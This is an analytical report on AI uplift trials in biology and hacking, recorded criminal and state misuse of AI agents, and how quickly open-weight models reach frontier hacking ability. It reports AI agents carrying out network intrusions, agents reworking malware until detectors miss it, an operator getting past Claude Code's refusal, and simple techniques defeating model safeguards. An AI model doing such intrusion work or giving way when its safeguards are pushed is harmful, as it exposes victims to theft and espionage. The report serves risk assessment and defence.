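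A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, points in the same direction but adds little evidence. About ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a useful protein, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in each group, a simple count of successes would reach significance only if the gap were at least as large as four to none.

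### Where the AI users failed

AI users sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Based on the count for OpenAI's and Google's models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells or a failed test would be an obvious thing to share when asking for advice. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

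Their use was light by the standards of late 2026. The heaviest user went through about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, around a seventieth of what AISI allowed a model for one long attempt at a cyber range.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many AI users in the DNA task requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. This reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, drew on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 AI users, 60 had requested materials, and the original researchers recorded 56 of them, including those who went on to use the wrong DNA, as having chosen correctly. Because only 12 succeeded, most of the AI users had at first seemed to fail at the hands-on lab work.

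| Stage of the DNA task (AI group) | People who reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate derived from the original records. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, since people who planned badly might also have failed in the laboratory. That seems likely, because careful planners are probably careful in the laboratory too.

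Wrong plans explain why AI users failed, but to explain why AI gave them no advantage we also need to know how well the internet group planned. Hong and colleagues found that AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no quicker to submit correct ones. They also found that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Choosing the pieces means comparing long strings of letters, which a computer can do and which requires no manual skill. The models of mid-2025 did not beat a search engine at this part of the trial, even though it was where they had the best chance of doing so.

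According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that most hindered participants. They also handle badly written prompts much better, which may matter more for novices than an improvement in the models' best answers. Until recently, users had to ask good questions to benefit from a model's knowledge, and novices often can't ask questions as precise as an expert's.

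Better advice could have raised the number of successes in the AI group from 12 to about 25, if all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had still succeeded. That would be 32% of the AI group, against 18% of the internet group. If the number who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, from four to eight, the difference from the internet group's five would still not have been statistically significant. A trial would need roughly 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A repeat with 153 people could therefore miss a real improvement in the models, unless the improvement is much larger than that or the researchers judge it by single tasks.

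### Missing skill or weak models

Some people attribute the trial's result to the novices' lack of hands-on, tacit knowledge. If they are right, better models would help more novices reach the bench with a workable plan but would hardly change the share of those novices who then succeed. If weak models were the main problem, that share should rise too, because a better model can also diagnose problems from a description or a photograph. A new trial could test this by recording who had a workable plan before counting who succeeded.

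The existing data support each explanation for part of the work. Before the trial, the researchers expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, evidently with help from videos. AI also seemed to help most reliably with the cell task, while it did not help with the DNA task, which involved more computing. If a lack of hands-on skill had been the only thing holding AI users back, we would expect AI to have helped more with the DNA task than with the cell task.

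But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA failed. Producing the virus was even harder. Of the people who had succeeded with the cells, only 14 of 53 AI users and nine of 42 in the internet group went on to produce it. Some of those who failed must have run out of time or chosen the wrong materials, so these figures don't isolate manual skill either.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can learn some difficult laboratory work, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens, because people who tried something similar and failed seldom become case studies. Chemistry also differs from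 work with living cells, which can die without a visible cause. The trial's internet group is better evidence that people can learn some difficult laboratory work, because it includes those who failed.

It is less clear whether newer models can supply a biologist's judgement than whether they can supply a plan. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five models on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each model received all the information the scientists had at the time and had to decide what to do next. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often used relevant knowledge that they had but had failed to apply without it.

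Those decisions are harder than anything in the Active Site trial, whose tasks are routine for a trained biologist. But the finding about hints means the same model may help an expert more than a novice, because an expert can supply the missing sentence and a novice usually can't.

In the DNA task, bad plans caused nearly twice as many failures as bench work did, and the best models no longer make the mistakes behind many of those plans. A repeat of the trial with late-2026 models would therefore probably find more uplift than the original, and bench work would probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Active Site has committed to repeating the trial.

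### Trials on paper

AI helps a great deal when people only have to answer questions or write plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, and some were identical, so the two studies' results must differ mainly because the tasks did.

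AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline says they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

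On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had AI. On molecular biology questions, for example, it scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for the novices. Many of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

AI gave novices no advantage in a long exercise on planning how to build a virus, the part of the study closest to Active Site's trial. They scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to read it, not search the literature for it. If they are right, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find information. However, the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is weak evidence.

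The sample is also less solid than the seemingly narrow range of 2.63 to 6.87 around the headline figure suggests. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered all the short questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 people had some programming experience and typically did one long task each. The study also reports that 89.6% of the AI users had little difficulty getting round safeguards, but this is the share who gave no sign of difficulty, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

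Anthropic has run trials in which doctoral-level biologists made plans on paper. In a trial it reported in 2025, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet when they planned how to reconstruct a virus. In trials of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people, reported in 2026, average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

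In the later trials, people with AI scored about 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet (0.64 against 0.37 out of 1). This ratio doesn't show that the newer model helps less, because the trials used different tasks and a score of 0.37 without AI limits the ratio to 2.7. The increase may make a large difference to an attacker or none, because a single critical error can make a plan useless.

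Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices found a gain in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. OpenAI ran a larger study in January 2024, with 50 experts and 50 biology students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain among experts fits the idea that people who know more can make better use of a model.

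*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the studies by Active Site and by Zhang's team as the most rigorous attempts so far to assess this risk empirically. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, because novices who had a correct answer could still fail in the laboratory by mistiming a step.

### When the model does the task itself

RAND has also compared how well people hack with and without AI. Its participants ranged from novices to technical users with some background in security. They had eight hours to attempt a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Using the best chatbots of August 2025 did not improve results by a statistically significant amount, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with a chatbot's help.

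In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, a program through which Anthropic's models can run commands on a user's computer. With the models available in April 2026, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

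The second study used a newer model, Opus 4.6, and ran it as an agent instead of a chatbot. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, six months after the models in the first study. If hacking time horizons double every five or six months, they doubled about once in that time, which seems too little to explain the change from almost no successes on the harder challenges to solving all of them. The switch from chatbot to agent probably explains much of the difference. Running the August 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show how much.

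Someone who hacks with a chatbot has to decide what to tell it, copy its commands correctly, recognise important error messages and notice when an approach is hopeless. A novice's ignorance therefore limits what they can do with the chatbot. An agent doesn't need a person for these steps, and it doesn't get tired or discouraged, so the novice only has to state the goal and keep the program running.

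With an agent, anyone who can install the program, even a novice, has a chance of success approaching the model's own. An expert may still do better by steering the agent, but the gap between novice and expert narrows. The difference between testing a model and running a trial with people also shrinks, so AISI's result on a hardened network, where a model worked alone, is fairly direct evidence about what a novice could attempt, unlike a high score on virology questions.

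Unlike in a real attack, nobody was defending the systems in the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", and call for tests with active defenders. In one case a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had done to the target, so defenders who don't fully clean up after a break-in may make the next one cheaper.

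In biology, an agent can do part of the work. Given the files, it could choose the pieces of DNA itself, so a novice would not need to know how to ask. The novice would still have to do the bench work, but a repeat of the Active Site trial should give some participants agents instead of chatbots. Otherwise it would test better models only as chatbots, which many people had already stopped using for difficult work.

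### Last year's models and no experts at the bench

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to an account by one of the trial's authors that METR (2026) published. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended. The paper came out six months after the last session, and the reanalysis nearly nine months after that. Setting up the trial had taken four people more than a year. A developer usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, so no trial of this kind can inform the decision to release the model it tests.

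METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside the quick tests, to check whether the quick tests are still meaningful. Finding skilled staff to run the trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading sets of biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model adds little once the participants are in place.

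This arrangement also depends on how developers release their models. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, a company that runs the model on its own service can still tighten the safeguards, even if a few months late, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

A trial can overstate or understate what real attackers could do. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and let them do the steps separately rather than as one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, and AI might or might not help with that. But participants could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and had four hours' training in how to use the models. Real attackers could take a year, and by now they may have used AI daily for several years. Most of these conditions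 affect people with and without AI alike, so their effect on success rates is easier to predict than their effect on uplift.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what each safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The Active Site trial measured whether chatbots from mid-2025 helped inexperienced people do five laboratory tasks. It supports the claim that the chatbots did not help enormously, but it can't support the claim that AI is useless for making biological weapons, and it contains no evidence about experts.

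The larger gap is in trials with experts. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both concern people who already have advanced training, and as of mid-2026 the published trials with such people had all used written exercises. METR explains that laboratory trials with experts are harder to run because teams of them are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer supervision. Researchers could start with harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, as Active Site did, and record how long experienced biologists take with and without AI. These biologists would often succeed either way, so a trial that only counted successes would miss most of the benefit they get from AI.

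## Recorded use of AI by attackers

Records of real misuse cover criminals and spies attacking defended systems, whereas trials use volunteers attacking systems that nobody defends. But the records include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Many of the most detailed public records come from Anthropic, which can examine what people asked Claude to do.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

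In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work of breaking into networks. The attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a sceptical assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers and the agent divided the work. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and gave it goals. Claude Code mapped networks, broke in through a flaw in a public server, collected credentials, moved between internal systems and packaged tens of thousands of records. The attackers set the strategy and directed the final transfer of the data. They compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

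No model available at the time could finish AISI's 32-step test range alone. The campaign succeeded anyway, probably because people directed it and could choose its targets. A model that fails a long test by itself may therefore already be useful in a real attack.

CSIS considers a different case more representative. In 2025 and 2026, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies, and personally directed every stage. Claude Code at first refused to help with reconnaissance, but within 40 minutes the operator had bypassed the refusal and was working on live systems.

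### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The study includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed and those whose activity it couldn't reconstruct.

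Each account received a risk score out of 100:

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user had it in a form that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Guru and colleagues add the parts instead of multiplying them, so an account with working malware but no known victim still gets a score. The score measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

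The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained 416 accounts, the 95% range for the increase would be 16 to 29 percentage points.

But the share of accounts above a cut-off can jump without much change in the typical account. If we assume the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a six-point rise in the average would be enough to produce the jump. Some of that rise could come from better models, since the score includes what the model can contribute. That would increase the help available to attackers, but it wouldn't mean they had changed what they do. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

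The techniques changed little. Use of AI to build attack tools fell by 12%, while its use to look up accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and its use to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves. Attackers seem to have begun moving from preparation to live operations, but the shift is much smaller than one would expect from the jump in risk ratings.

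Over the whole year, only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The group behind the November 2025 campaign scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the agent carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

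### Spies, criminals and a hacktivist in 2026

By 2026, attackers of very different kinds were working in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these five:

| Attackers | Targets | What they used AI for | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Phishing, intrusions, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |
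| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Finding credentials, exploring systems, extracting data | In one breach, data from about 200 customers of a single provider |
| Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for unknown flaws, reconnaissance, intrusions | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's systems |
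| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Reconnaissance, writing exploits, building a search engine for stolen personal data | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel booking sites | Parallel reconnaissance and exploitation | Keys stolen from an AI vendor, but no access to the unreleased Claude model the attacker wanted |

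In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic gives no time for the same people working without AI, so the figure doesn't show how much AI helped. Anthropic also says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is its investigators' judgement.

AI's contribution is clearer in the espionage group's rebuilding of malware. Once a security product can recognise a piece of malware, the attackers have to change it, which used to take skilled work. This group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools and kept modifying the tools until they went undetected. Defenders who rely on recognising known files can no longer count on slowing such a group down for long.

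People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to profit from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an operation's degree of automation is a poor predictor of its harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't belong with these cases, because no human attacker directed the models.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

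CSIS argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. CrowdStrike, a security company, counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on known techniques. The figure also depends on which groups are classed as AI-enabled. When an established group starts using AI, attacks it would have launched anyway can be added to the total.

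Anthropic largely agrees about the methods, reporting that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique and that the attackers relied on stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched equipment. However, the hacktivist successfully exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software on at least four sites, and one of the Chinese-speaking team's automated workflows flagged more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month.

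CSIS's claim that AI is not generating zero-day exploits at scale therefore looks weaker now. A dozen possible flaws do not amount to a dozen working exploits, but they came from one workflow running on models less capable than Astra.

AI can also make familiar attacks such as phishing more effective. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones.

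CSIS and Anthropic disagree more about who benefits. CSIS expects attackers with moderate skills and resources to gain most, because they can recognise mistakes in a model's output but previously lacked the resources to work at this speed. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases in Anthropic's report fit the CSIS view somewhat better. One member of the Chinese-speaking team had been an intern at a security company, and the hacktivist had built a custom scanning tool.

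However, a selection of notable cases would overrepresent skilled attackers even if many novices were also getting help. CSIS's explanation also fits chatbots better than agents, because agents depend much less on the user's skill, as RAND's experiment showed.

### Losses reported to the FBI

Reported losses from cybercrime have risen steeply, but the timing doesn't point to AI as the main cause. People reported losses of $4.2 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2020, $10.3 billion for 2022 and $16.6 billion for 2024. Losses grew by a factor of about 2.5 from 2020 to 2022, a period that was nearly over when ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, and by a factor of 1.6 over the next two years.

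The number of complaints rose much less, from about 792,000 in 2020 to 860,000 in 2024, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $19,300. If AI mainly let criminals reach far more people, we would expect a larger rise in complaints. Investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, accounts for about half of the increase in losses, and it was growing quickly before chatbots were common.

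AI may still have contributed, particularly to frauds that depend on long conversations. Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps where about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 each. The studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human. Someone who lost money this way might report a romance scam to the FBI without knowing that AI was involved, so the FBI can't work out AI's share from complaints alone. Totals also depend on how willing people are to report and on the price of cryptocurrency.

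### Terrorism and biological research

Terrorists have tried to use AI, but there is little public evidence of how much it has helped them. In an October 2025 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance (RNZ, 2025). He also warned against "hype and scaremongering".

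A year later, McCallum's account of terrorist use had changed little. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that this potential had not yet been realised, but that McCallum said AI was already "supercharging" some other threats, especially in cybersecurity.

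CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators reportedly state that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. This is only an accusation, and the mention of YouTube makes it hard to tell what ChatGPT added. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and attackers have little reason to replace methods that work.

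On chemical and biological weapons, CSIS finds that most terrorist groups have shown limited interest in mass killing with disease, partly because an outbreak could reach their own supporters. CSIS is more concerned about cults and people who want destruction for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers, yet achieved only limited weaponisation. Better technical advice might help such a group, but it would still need materials, a laboratory and people who could keep the work secret.

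Anthropic's five biological cases are different because they involve working scientists. The company does not assert that any of them intended harm. It was concerned that the research could also serve a weapons programme and that the users had hidden who or where they were.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports the cases as misuse that the company had stopped, which is only partly right:

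- In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The company banned the platform that had sent it, but the operator was back within days and began routing biology questions to more permissive models.
- In the second, the filters kept a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with planning and analysis over several weeks.
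- In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- The fourth and fifth concerned toxins and went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds.

The cases show that specialists in sensitive fields value frontier models enough to evade restrictions on their use, but not that anyone came closer to a weapon. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

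The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack is also weak evidence that the risk hasn't changed, because biological attacks are rare. If AI had doubled their rate from one every 20 years to one every ten, the chance of a year with no attack would fall only from 95% to 90%.

### Selected cases and unseen ones

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has identified and are not typical, so ordinary misuse is probably less impressive. The company also has mixed motives for publishing. Such a report advertises its models' power and its vigilance, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic was then planning to sell shares to the public. But customers also learn from the report that criminals used Claude to rob other companies, sometimes with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

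A collection of striking cases doesn't establish a trend, but it doesn't show that serious misuse is rare either, because the most successful attackers may never be caught. Anthropic can't investigate attacks that use other companies' models, and no developer has logs from open-weight models running on an attacker's own computer. Use of Claude can be hidden too. The platform in the first biological case used a service that retained no data, which hid what its users asked.

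Choosing striking cases makes the average case look worse than it is, and failing to detect cases makes their number look too small, so these two biases don't cancel out.

Comparing independent records, as biologists do to estimate animal populations, could give a rough estimate of how many attacks go unrecorded. Microsoft, for example, had separately described a method that the espionage group used to steal data and deliver malware. Suppose one organisation finds 40 AI-assisted attacks, another finds 50, and ten are on both lists. The first organisation has found a fifth of the second's cases. If it also found a fifth of all attacks, the total would be about 200. This estimate would probably be too low, because companies share leads and tend to spot the same careless attackers.

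### What past attacks imply about newer models

The records cover older models than those attackers can use when the records are published. Guru and colleagues published in June 2026 on activity that began in March 2025. Indian investigators filed their charge sheet six months after the Delhi bombing. Anthropic's latest cases end in August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

None of Anthropic's cyber or biological cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards worked, but Mythos was never open to the general public, and attackers had little time to use Fable. So the absence of cases is weak evidence of how much those models would help an attacker with full access.

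The records are more informative about how quickly methods spread. A suspected state group ran a largely automated campaign in late 2025, and by spring 2026 a single hacktivist was using agents in a similar way. Software for running such agents is now free to download. Attackers who already work like this can switch to a better model without learning a new method, so the next increase in model capability could affect victims sooner than the last one did.

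Measuring that increase would require a source of cases other than the accounts developers have banned. Firms that investigate break-ins see attacks made with any model or with none. If they recorded how long each attacker took to get from first access to theft, and how many other victims the attacker had, they could compare the months before and after a major release. A sudden change in both, especially among small groups of attackers, would be better evidence that the new model helped them than another striking case.

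## How soon attackers can use what the best models can do

Attackers who already run agents can switch to a better model on the day they get access to it. Most attackers had to wait until well after the announcement to use the strongest hacking models of 2026, because the developers restricted access. The wait ends at the latest when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, which took roughly four to seven months in 2026.

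### Why a better model may not help attackers at first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, it offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). About 40 organisations got access (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The best model available to nearly every attacker was therefore the same after the announcement as before it.

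OpenAI gives more customers access but checks who they are. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several tiers, and customers who pass stricter identity checks get models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer automatic refusals, but requests that could cause real harm remain prohibited. It has released a security version of each recent generation to vetted users: GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. A source told Axios that the May version was roughly on a par with Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's decision to withhold its model was therefore enough to keep that level of ability scarce for only a month. After that, attackers' access also depended on how well OpenAI vetted its customers.

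On 12 June, the US government added its own restriction, an export-control directive described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models Anthropic had already released. Nationality is a crude guide to intent, so the directive shut out a Canadian hospital's security staff along with foreign spies, but did not stop American criminals. It also did not cover models from other countries.

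Refusals and monitoring apply to people who already have access. A refusal stops one request, while monitoring looks for patterns across many requests so the developer can close the account. Both also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a server looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates, and GPT-5.6-Cyber was partly a response to that problem.

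Price is the weakest barrier to attackers using these models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also got less far. The latter two are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Running a large model privately is harder. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Many attackers would instead rent the model from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor what they do.

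### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the delay by testing an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model with about the same score, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, so the delay was four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the delay was nearly seven months. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

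The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research compared time horizons for hacking and found a delay of 5.7 months. Epoch AI measures the delay in general ability with an index that combines many tests. It also has an index for hacking, which Barry applied to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Index of general ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
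| AISI's hacking tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus's hacking time horizons | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A delay of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus's delay happens to equal its doubling time since 2024, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could. Epoch AI's four-month delay corresponds to 8 points on its general index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

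These figures all show how long ago closed models had the ability that open-weight models have now. A forecaster wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models. The two lags are equal only if both kinds of model improve steadily at the same pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were sudden jumps in ability, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat them.

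### Checking the forecast for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so Lyptus's 5.7 months would put an open-weight equivalent at 28 September. By one reading, an equivalent came out a month before that. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners tested the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The release came about 4.7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

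The day after the calculated date, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build a complete exploit by themselves. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to warn about open weights. But Lambert, who defends open models, also considers GLM-5.3 the open model that crossed the Mythos threshold (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

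Barry's result is less favourable to GLM-5.3. It puts the model six to seven months behind closed models, level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it comes close to Mythos Preview on that work but falls behind on a wider mix of tests.

Moonshot AI released a second Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on one of the ranges Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show which is better. Mythos 5 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, attackers could download an equivalent of Mythos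 Preview within about seven months of its announcement, and possibly within five.

The forecast of late September falls inside that range. That is a good result for a simple calculation applied to one of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, but one case isn't enough to establish that the delay is stable. The delay also varies considerably between releases. In July the previous Kimi model, K3, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder.

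Closed models have meanwhile improved: GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise considers it likely that open-weight models will reach the present closed frontier in 2027. A change of policy is the main thing that could upset these dates. Z.ai's two-week pause suggests that at least one Chinese developer has begun to weigh the risk of publishing, and a longer pause or a government order would lengthen the delay regardless of what the models can do.

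### How well safeguards hold

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that the two developers' safeguards differ. But the tests were simple, and real attackers have persuaded Claude to help them break into networks, so the results are poor evidence that Claude's safeguards are hard to beat.

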